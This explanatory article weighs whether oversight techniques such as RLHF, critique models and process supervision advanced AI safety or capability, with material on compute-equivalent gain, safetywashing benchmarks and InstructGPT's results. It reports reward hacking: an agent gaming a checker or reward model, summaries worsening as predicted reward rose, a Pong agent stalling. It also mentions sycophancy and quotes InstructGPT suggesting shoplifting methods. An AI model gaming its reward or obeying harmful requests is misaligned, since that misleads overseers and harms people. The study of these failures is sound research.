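# Did AI oversight techniques buy safety or capability? RLHF, critique models, process supervision, self-consistency and constitutional methods

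## Why supervising an AI system can also make it more capable

An oversight technique is a method for judging an AI system's behaviour and using those judgements to train the system, choose among its outputs or check them. Researchers worried about the safety of future AI developed several of these techniques to find and correct bad behaviour, and companies adopted them because they improved products. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Some of the people who developed RLHF at OpenAI had long-term safety in mind. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with the success of ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought language models to the general public in late 2022. People in the field still disagree about how much this work contributed to safety, how much it contributed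 to capability, and how much of the progress would have happened without it.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the first stage of development, called pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous body of text and adjust its weights until it predicts the next token well. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

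The result is a base model, which contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use because it continues text instead of answering questions. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, that a base model asked for the capital of France may reply with more quiz questions, since quiz questions usually come in lists. Lambert gave a large base model from Meta the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

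The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. People, or a stronger model, write good responses to a set of instructions, and developers train their model to give each token of those responses a higher probability. This teaches the model to imitate, which has limits. Verma fine-tuned a model on examples in which someone searched the web, found the results inadequate and searched again with a better query. On a real question, the model searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had learned to imitate searching without learning to judge when to stop. Even a model that imitated perfectly could only match whoever wrote the examples.

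In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts, something scores each one, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Supervised fine-tuning increases log π(d | x), where d is the demonstrated response. Reinforcement learning increases the average of r(x, y) over responses y that the model itself produces, where r is the score. No demonstration appears in the reinforcement-learning objective, so the quality of r caps the model's skill, rather than the skill of the demonstrator.

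Developers get the reward r in two main ways. For RLHF, they ask people which of two outputs is better, fit a reward model to many of these comparisons, and use that model's scores. For reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they use a program that checks whether the answer matches or the code passes its tests. Lambert describes preference training as mostly about style and tastes that are hard to quantify, with a "smaller bump in capabilities", and verifiable rewards as a way to boost performance in domains where a program can check the answer.

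Post-training is all the training a model receives after pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger pretraining runs. So methods for judging outputs, which could once seem like a minor final step, now contribute to the stage of development where much of the progress happens.

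### One signal, two uses

Anything that separates good outputs from bad ones can catch failures, and it can also pick out better outputs or train a model to produce them.

This double use was part of the safety plan from the start. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, explained the reasoning in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). In the simplest plausible strategies for alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend), humans evaluate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Developers then train the model to produce actions that score well. Christiano expected simple versions to have problems, partly because consequences are hard to evaluate, but he thought many of the fixes would keep the same structure.

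An example with invented numbers shows how the two uses differ. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 work and 40 contain a fault. A checker flags 30 of the faulty programs and, by mistake, 6 of the working ones.

When the checker is used as a warning, it sends 36 of the 100 programs to a human reviewer, who rejects the 30 faulty ones and approves the 6 correct ones. Of the 70 programs that go into use, 10 (14%) are faulty, compared with 40% without the checker. The model is unchanged and still writes 40 faulty programs in every 100, but a person now knows about most of them.

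Suppose there is no reviewer, and the software discards each flagged program and requests another until one passes. Of every 64 programs that pass, 54 work, so the customer gets working code 84% of the time instead of 60%. This takes about one and a half attempts per program. The system as a whole is better at programming, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

The developer can go further and use the checker's verdict as the training reward, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag. If training only shifted the model's output onto programs that pass, in the same proportions as before, the model would write working code 84% of the time on the first attempt. That is a clear gain in capability. But about 16 in every 100 programs would still be faulty, all with faults the checker can't detect, so a reviewer who relied on its warnings would get none.

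The score also doesn't distinguish working code from code with undetected faults. If hidden faults are easier to produce than working code, more training can favour them. Something like this happened in one of Verma's runs, where the training score stayed at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma argues that a program can still check the wrong thing, even though it can't be flattered like a learned judge.

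### Capability, safety and the terms that connect them

Capability means how well a system can perform tasks, regardless of how anyone uses it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes general capabilities in terms of accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. Even with this definition, it can be unclear whether a system has become more capable. In Verma's small-scale experiments, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the first attempt by about two points but lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 tries by about three. A user who asks only once would consider the model improved, even though the range of problems it could solve shrank slightly.

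A safety gain is a reduction in harmful, deceptive or unintended behaviour, or a better chance of detecting it, beyond what a more capable model would show anyway. The last condition matters most because, as Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safetywashing*, more capable systems have fewer random accidents, though they could also do more harm in malicious hands. They want safety research to improve on what ordinary development would achieve. By that test, the drop in ordinary bugs after the model trains against the checker is a capability gain, since any better programmer writes fewer bugs. If the checker also catches deliberate sabotage, which might continue even as the programmer improves, its warnings to the reviewer are a safety gain.

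Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the distinction with three models. Model A is the starting point. Model B scores higher than A on some measure of safety and the same on general capability, while Model C scores higher on both. B is clearly safer than A, but it is hard to say whether C is, because added capability can reduce some dangers and increase others. They call the extra capability in C a "capabilities externality", also known as capability spillover.

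Hendrycks and Mazeika give human feedback as one example of supervision that can also make a model more capable. Users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences about summaries, answers and code is partly training for intelligence. Truthfulness is another example. A model can become more truthful by being right more often (capability), by matching its stated confidence to how often it is right (calibration), or by not asserting what it "believes" to be false (honesty). Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers who want a clear safety gain to work on calibration and honesty and leave plain accuracy to others.

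The alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up, or the extra resources it spends, to use a safer method. Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021, describes three forms in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. Developers can also measure it in extra computation, so if the safer model always needs two attempts to match the baseline, the tax is 100%. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's first RLHF-trained language model for customers, Leike roughly guesses that this was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment adds before release. The alignment steps for GPT-3 took about nine months, but OpenAI could do them in three by the time Leike wrote.

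Alignment methods have sometimes caused only a small measured loss of capability. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) tested one of the lightest methods, a prompt that sets the model up as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They found that it slightly lowered scores on standard tests and concluded that it had little effect on larger models.

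In a competitive market, the alignment tax determines whether anyone adopts a method. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with cautious restrictions and was used less than rivals with fewer restrictions, though the products also differed in other ways. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of this debate, calls the best case "No Tax", where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. But the tax can also be negative, because some alignment training improves benchmark scores, and most OpenAI customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. A method with a negative tax makes the model perform better by definition, so it can spread without regulation or persuasion, but the better performance also makes people suspect that the method is capability research.

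Differential progress is progress that advances safety more than capability, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued for "differential technological development" in the early 2000s. Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could influence the speed and order in which technologies arrive. He argued that they should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. For example, vaccines should come before engineered pathogens. An advance that helps attack and defence equally is neutral on this view.

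Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the idea to AI by asking researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, and to report both. This is hard to do. Researchers can express some capability gains as a compute-equivalent gain (the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement), but comparing these gains with safety gains also requires a measure of safety and an estimate of what would have happened without the work.

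### Five techniques

The techniques at issue are these:

- RLHF trains a model against a reward model that developers have fitted to human comparisons of outputs.
- Critique models write criticisms of another model's output, so that human raters notice flaws they would otherwise miss.
- Process supervision gives feedback on each step of the work that leads to a result, where outcome supervision looks at the result alone.
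- Self-consistency has a model solve the same problem many times, writing out its reasoning each time (a chain of thought), and takes the most common final answer.
- Constitutional methods hand much of the rating to a model, which judges outputs against a written list of principles.

Safety was a stated aim of RLHF, critique models and constitutional methods. Christiano's account of RLHF is the most explicit about motive. He writes that before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they took no interest in the deeper ways it might fail. Making it work was meant to get them interested in those failures. Proponents of process supervision wanted both reasoning that people could follow and approve and better results in mathematics.

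Google researchers introduced self-consistency in 2022 to get more right answers on reasoning problems, with no safety purpose. People later used agreement among a model's answers as a sign of whether to trust them, so in this case a capability technique became an oversight technique rather than the reverse.

### Three meanings of "share of impact"

People who debate what share of a technique's impact went to capability may be asking at least three different questions, and they often answer one when their opponent asked another. The first is how the technique affects a given model, which can be tested by training the model with and without it and comparing the results. The second is how it affects products and investment, which depends on whether customers can use the model and whether that brings in money. The third is how much sooner it causes more powerful systems to arrive.

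All of these appear in the argument that followed Christiano's post. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, commented that RLHF was about the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He was using a claim about a model to support a claim about investment. Christiano responded at every level. He said that RLHF made a modest difference to the quality of OpenAI's models, and that ChatGPT took off largely because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try. He thought training on good example dialogues would have had much the same effect, and that somebody was going to do RLHF sooner or later.

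Habryka could be wrong about the effect on the model and still right about the effect on investment, since a modest improvement may be enough to make a product usable. A large improvement to a model can also have almost no effect on when later systems arrive. If a competitor would have built the checker that raises the share of working code from 60% to 84% a month later, and nobody made use of that month, later systems arrive no sooner.

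Another commenter concluded that RLHF research must then have been neutral overall, because others would have done it anyway. Christiano disagreed, arguing that most work in science and engineering has an effect mainly by making things happen sooner or in a different way. The same point applies to RLHF's safety benefits. Christiano's case for RLHF rests heavily on later safety methods that build on it, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, and those methods might also have been developed anyway at some other time.

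## How capability gains and safety gains can be measured

Researchers can test a model with and without a technique, but the results for different techniques often come in units that are hard to compare. A paper on RLHF may report how often people preferred the new model's answers, while a paper on process supervision reports the share of mathematics problems solved. A ten-point gain on one test may be a bigger improvement than a ten-point gain on another, and neither score shows how much safety is equivalent to a given amount of capability.

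Three tools each address part of this problem. Compute-equivalent gain expresses capability improvements in a common unit. A correlation method from Ren and colleagues tests whether a safety benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) measures anything other than capability. The safety-capabilities ratio compares safety gains with capability gains.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Language models generally improve as developers spend more computation on training them, so training compute can serve as a currency. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used it to compare techniques that improve a model after pretraining. They calculate the gain in four steps:

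1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique. C should be the smallest amount of compute that reaches p.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A result of 5 means that the technique raised the score as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

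One example is Toolformer, a fairly small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The underlying model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 20 times as many. With its tools, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so its compute-equivalent gain on those tests is above 20. On another set of questions, it beat a model with about 7 times its training compute, so the gain there is above 7. In translation, it showed no significant improvement even though it could use a translator, so the gain is about 1.

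These figures are lower bounds because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They searched published results for cases where a smaller model with the technique beat a larger model without it. Such a pair shows that matching the technique would take more compute than the larger model used, but not how much more. Toolformer and GPT-3 also belong to different model families, so part of the gap may not come from tool use.

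A point estimate needs an assumption about how scores grow with compute. Davidson and colleagues sometimes assume that multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. If r times the compute adds a points and the technique adds b points, the gain is r^(b/a). They applied this to LATS, a program that has a language model explore and test several courses of action. LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler agent program on a question-answering benchmark. GPT-4, with roughly ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5, scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5. The estimated gain from LATS is therefore 10^(39/15), or about 400.

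Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain, and the formula shows why. If the gap between the two GPT models had been 10 points instead of 15, the same 39 points would have produced a gain of nearly 8,000. A huge gain can therefore reflect how little extra compute helps on that benchmark rather than how powerful the technique is.

Each figure also applies to only one benchmark. Davidson and colleagues used the same kind of curve-fitting to estimate the gain when Google researchers trained a language model further on carefully cleaned scientific text. They got 1,700 on a set of hard mathematics problems and 5 on a set of easier ones, and thought some of these estimates were implausibly high. Researchers who introduce a technique also tend to pick benchmarks on which it does well, which raises published gains.

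Estimates of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out its reasoning, vary widely with the models and benchmarks used. With Google's PaLM models, the gain was about 9 on two sets of mathematics problems. But the largest PaLM model was undertrained for its size, which made extra compute look less useful and the technique look more useful. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with models from Anthropic, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks were less mathematical, so the drop isn't all due to the models. The calculation failed on the eighth benchmark because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

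A technique can also help large models more than small ones, or the reverse. The measured gain then depends on whether one calculates how much more compute the plain model needs to match the improved one, or how much less the improved model needs to match the plain one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses the second calculation and treats the gain as a function f(C), where the better method needs only C/f(C) compute to match what the older one does with C. A single multiplier gives the gain at only one amount of compute. The estimates from Davidson and colleagues come from models of 2020 to 2023, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026.

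Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5 and many were above 20, while the extra training usually took less than 1% as much computation as pretraining. Some of them need much more computation for each answer, which the measure doesn't include (LATS used about 80 times as much per programming problem). But even if many of the figures are several times too high, developers can clearly get a lot of capability after pretraining with little extra training. Davidson and colleagues left out benchmarks of safety, alignment and fairness, so their figures cover only capability.

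### Safety benchmarks that track capability

To measure safety gains, researchers need tests on which a model doesn't score better just by being more capable. Ren and colleagues developed a way to check whether a test meets this condition. They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as medicine, mathematics and everyday reasoning. They put these scores into a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1.

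They then calculated the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most across models. Multiplying B by PC₁ gives each model a single capability score. Among the chat models, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks.

For each safety benchmark, they ranked the same models by safety and compared that order with the order by capability. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which, if there are no ties, is

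ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the top two have swapped places, ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. Identical orders give 100%, unrelated orders about 0, and exactly opposite orders −100%.

The table gives some of the results for chat models and, from a separate calculation, for 27 base models. A higher score always means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to behave less safely.

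| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Right answers about long texts | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that a model judge rates highly | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| GPQA | Right answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | −31.4% | −79.2% |
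| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% | −48.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% | −65.6% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard, the first four tests in the table are capability tests, and a developer could report progress on any of them just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were open to it.

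RLHF trains models to give answers that people prefer, and MT-Bench measures roughly the same thing. Researchers have used GPQA and QuALITY to study scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems whose work they can't fully judge. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the work called scalable oversight is work on improving accuracy.

### Comparing models and testing a technique

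The correlations don't fully support that conclusion, because Ren and colleagues compared different models rather than testing the same model before and after applying a technique.

Suppose five models, in order of capability, score 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a test of truthfulness, so the correlation between capability and truthfulness is 100%. A new training method then adds 10 points to every model's score without changing its capabilities. The correlation is still 100%, even though the safety gain did not come from greater capability. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a method improves only safety either, since a method that raises an uncorrelated safety score may also make the particular model more capable.

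The same goes for scalable oversight. A model's own accuracy on GPQA, a science exam, measures capability. An oversight experiment could use the same questions to test whether some kind of help lets people who don't know the answers judge a fixed model's answers better. The correlation across models doesn't predict what that experiment would find.

Ren and colleagues' own example, the calibration of a model's stated confidence, shows the difference nicely. A common measure is the Brier score. In its simplest form, it is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It splits into two parts:

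Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))],

where c is the stated confidence, a(c) is the share of answers given with that confidence that are right, and E is the average over all answers. The first part is calibration error. The second part shrinks as the model gets better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it is small for any very accurate model.

A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has a squared calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.24. A second model that is right 90% of the time but always states 75% confidence has a squared calibration error of 0.15² = 0.0225 and a Brier score of 0.0225 + 0.09 = 0.1125. Lower is better on both measures, so the second model has a much better Brier score even though it is worse calibrated.

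Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. RMS calibration error, which is the square root of the first part of the Brier score, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score can therefore be misleading when used to rank models, but Ren and colleagues accept that it may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, because the model's accuracy then has little room to change.

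Ren and colleagues think norms telling researchers to hold the model fixed are too weak. In research on image classifiers that must cope with blurred or noisy pictures, early measures controlled for general accuracy, but later work moved to measures that didn't. The group prefers benchmarks with the control built in. That is sensible for a public leaderboard, but for judging what RLHF or process supervision did, a comparison on a fixed model is better evidence than any correlation.

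### Objections and later studies

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summarised the study on LessWrong, where a commenter called shash42 raised a more basic problem. Newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training, so the two can rise together without one causing the other. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with a lot of safety training. The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations aren't causal and that they depend on the choice of models. He defended them as a starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow.

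The jailbreak results fit shash42's objection. Among base models, which have had no training to refuse, the more capable ones were much less resistant to jailbreaks. Among chat models, this correlation was less than half as strong, probably because developers had given them different amounts of safety training.

adamk and colleagues hope for training methods that make safety improve along with capability. If every developer adopted such a method, the correlation between safety and capability scores would rise. To anyone judging by correlations, the safety benchmark would start to look like a capability test because the method had worked. This may already have happened to some extent with RLHF, since MT-Bench and TruthfulQA both have higher correlations with capability among chat models than among base models. But adamk said the differences between the two groups were smaller and less consistent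 than the team had expected.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores. A benchmark is useful for safetywashing only if its score rises a lot with capability. MACHIAVELLI scores hardly changed from model to model, so its −49.9% correlation reflects the order of nearly equal results.

Two studies from 2026 support the main warning but suggest that the individual percentages are less reliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels as safe, had a correlation with MMLU of 85% across the first nine models but only 16% across 20. For the same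 20 models, balanced accuracy, which also gives credit for spotting the unsafe records, had a correlation of 71%. Two of the benchmarks seemed to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of −64%, but across 18 models the correlation was +2%. Ren and colleagues used more models, but 26 is still a small sample, and many of them came from the same few families.

Wang and colleagues also found that R-Judge's headline score, F1, can reward a model for labelling every record unsafe without judging any of them. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that labels everything unsafe scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, which gives a score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models.

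In the larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found another clear case of a safety test that tracks capability. BBQ is a set of questions about people from different social groups, meant to reveal bias, but its accuracy score ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had found much the same for the BBQ questions in which the text makes the answer clear (76.8%). According to Desai and colleagues, recent commercial model releases often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

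They also found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often rank models quite differently. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Ren and colleagues' data. Many of the benchmarks that don't track capability barely correlate with one another, apart from three jailbreak tests. Capability benchmarks share a strong common factor, which is why a single capability score works fairly well. Nobody has found an equivalent for safety, so anyone claiming that a technique made a model "safer" needs to name the behaviour that improved.

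### The safety-capabilities ratio

Hendrycks and Mazeika loosely call the balance between safety and capability a safety-capabilities ratio. They recommend checking whether a new method improves this ratio by measuring the method's effect on both a specific safety metric and scores that correlate with general capability.

Their example is anomaly detection, in which a system recognises that an input is unlike its usual inputs, so that it can stop or alert someone. They plotted image classifiers by their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and by how well they detected anomalies. More accurate classifiers were generally better at detecting anomalies. A method that raised accuracy moved a classifier along this trend, so it made the classifier no safer than ordinary progress would have. A method could also improve detection without changing accuracy much, which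 put the classifier above the trend.

A method's distance above the trend is a more useful measure than the ratio of its safety gain to its capability gain. Suppose that, among ordinary models, every 10 points of accuracy come with 5 points of anomaly detection. A method that adds 10 points of accuracy and 5 of detection only matches the trend, so it does not count as a safety gain here. A method that adds 2 points of accuracy and 9 of detection beats the trend by 8 points. The ratios for these methods would be 0.5 and 4.5, but these values depend on the scales of the two tests. The ratio also becomes infinite when a method has no effect on capability. The trend is a correlation across models, so it can shift with the sample, as it did for Wang and colleagues.

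Converting safety gains into training compute wouldn't solve the problem of units. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, and if that pattern holds, no amount of training compute C′ would match a method that reduces sycophancy. The conversion therefore fails in exactly the cases where a safety technique does something that scaling wouldn't.

### Four questions for each technique

No single number can divide a technique's impact into capability and safety. It is more practical to put the same four questions to each of the five techniques:

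- **What did it do to performance?** The best evidence is a test of the same model with and without the technique. A compute-equivalent gain helps with scale, provided that it comes with the name of the benchmark and the models.
- **What did it do to unsafe behaviour?** This also needs a fixed model, and a test that doesn't simply track capability. Better detection counts as well.
- **Who adopted it, and for what?** A technique's effect on the world depends on how people actually use it, which may not be what its inventors had in mind.
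- **Would it have come anyway?** Benchmarks can't settle this, so the evidence has to come from the history of who was working on what, and when.

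## RLHF: what it changed in the models themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests of language models before and after RLHF. People strongly preferred the RLHF models, but scores on exams and language benchmarks moved much less and sometimes fell. The RLHF models made up fewer facts, and resisted harmful requests better if developers had collected comparisons for that purpose. But a model trained on people's judgements can learn to exploit mistakes in those judgements.

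### How RLHF works

Developers usually start with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and gives a score r(x, y). The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

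The scores have to predict the raters' choices. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The loss is −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. If A leads by one point, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together.

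This loss depends only on which responses raters picked, not on whether those responses are true or safe. A mistake that raters tend to like therefore gets a high score.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to increase the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the model's current probability of giving response y and π₀ is the probability before reinforcement learning began. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The average of the log ratio is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. OpenAI set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT. If training made a response 1,000 times as likely as before, that response would lose 0.02 × log 1,000, or about 0.14 points.

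The main reason for the penalty, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the model may otherwise exploit errors in the reward model. Those errors are most likely in responses unlike any the raters compared. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives a second reason, which is that the penalty discourages the model from writing the same kind of response every time.

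### From simulated robots to summaries

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari players. Researchers had previously used the method only on much simpler tasks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the one that looked closer to the goal. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward function. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat one trained on the real score, because raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

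Researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. It isn't clear how anyone would write a reward function for a backflip. The research aimed to teach machines what people want when they can recognise it but can't specify it, so the backflip was a success for oversight. It was also a new skill for the robot, which means that in these experiments the capability gain and the improvement in supervision were the same thing.

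An early warning also came from an agent playing Pong. When its reward model learned only from clips collected at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept the ball in play endlessly.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the same approach to language models, with raters choosing the best of four responses. The summaries that came out of it mostly copied sentences from the original text. Raters liked this, but the researchers thought the summaries were poor. Stiennon's group therefore trained its raters closely for the next attempt, until they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. (The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.)

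Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of posts on Reddit, a discussion site. Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to those written by the people who posted them 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only with supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from the RLHF models' longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered their scores by about five percentage points, but raters still preferred a larger RLHF model's summaries about 65% of the time.

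The comparison isn't quite fair to supervised fine-tuning, though. Raters spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and the group couldn't afford to have them put the same effort into writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate. The 18-point gap therefore reflects both reinforcement learning and a lot of careful human work.

The group also tested what happens when training moves a model further from its starting point to raise its score. The summaries improved at first, then got worse even as the reward model's predictions of how much people would like them kept rising. Eventually, higher scores went with summaries that people liked less. The score is useful only up to a point, and developers can't find that point without going back to human judges.

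### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended RLHF from summarization to nearly every task OpenAI's customers asked for. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some prompts and ranked four to nine responses to each of the others. Ranking nine responses gives 36 comparisons, which made the data cheaper to collect.

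Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10¹⁵ operations per second), and its final training run took 60. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640, so the extra training used less than 2% as much computation.

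Supervised fine-tuning accounts for only part of this improvement. InstructGPT won 73% of the time against a GPT-3 fine-tuned only to imitate the contractors' answers. That is some evidence against Christiano's later view that training on good example dialogues would have had much the same effect, although here too the RLHF model benefited from extra human work.

The first version of the training substantially reduced performance on standard language benchmarks. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models, without worked examples in the prompt. F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with the expected one, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

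| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation (% right) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE: whether one statement follows from another (% right) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| SQuAD v2: questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
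| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The last column shows the model OpenAI called InstructGPT. To limit the losses, the team added a term, γ log π(text), to the reinforcement learning objective so that the model kept training on ordinary pretraining text. This recovered most of the loss on SQuAD v2 and in translation but little of it on DROP. Strengthening the drift penalty worked less well. In tests on the smallest model, even raising the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its usual value did not restore the scores.

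Most of the loss on DROP came with supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. F1 also falls when a correct answer includes extra words, so some of the decline may reflect a change in style rather than a loss of skill. The benchmark losses were still an alignment tax.

The safety results were uneven. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers on tasks that required it to stick to a text the user supplied, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3.

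Toxicity (insulting or hateful text) was about 25% lower in InstructGPT than in GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request, the two models were about equally toxic. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic, with an average automatic toxicity score of 0.40 against GPT-3's 0.29.

So the training had mostly made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee. OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, and the model learned to give the kind of answers they rewarded.

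### Training against harmful requests

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm. Some crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful response.

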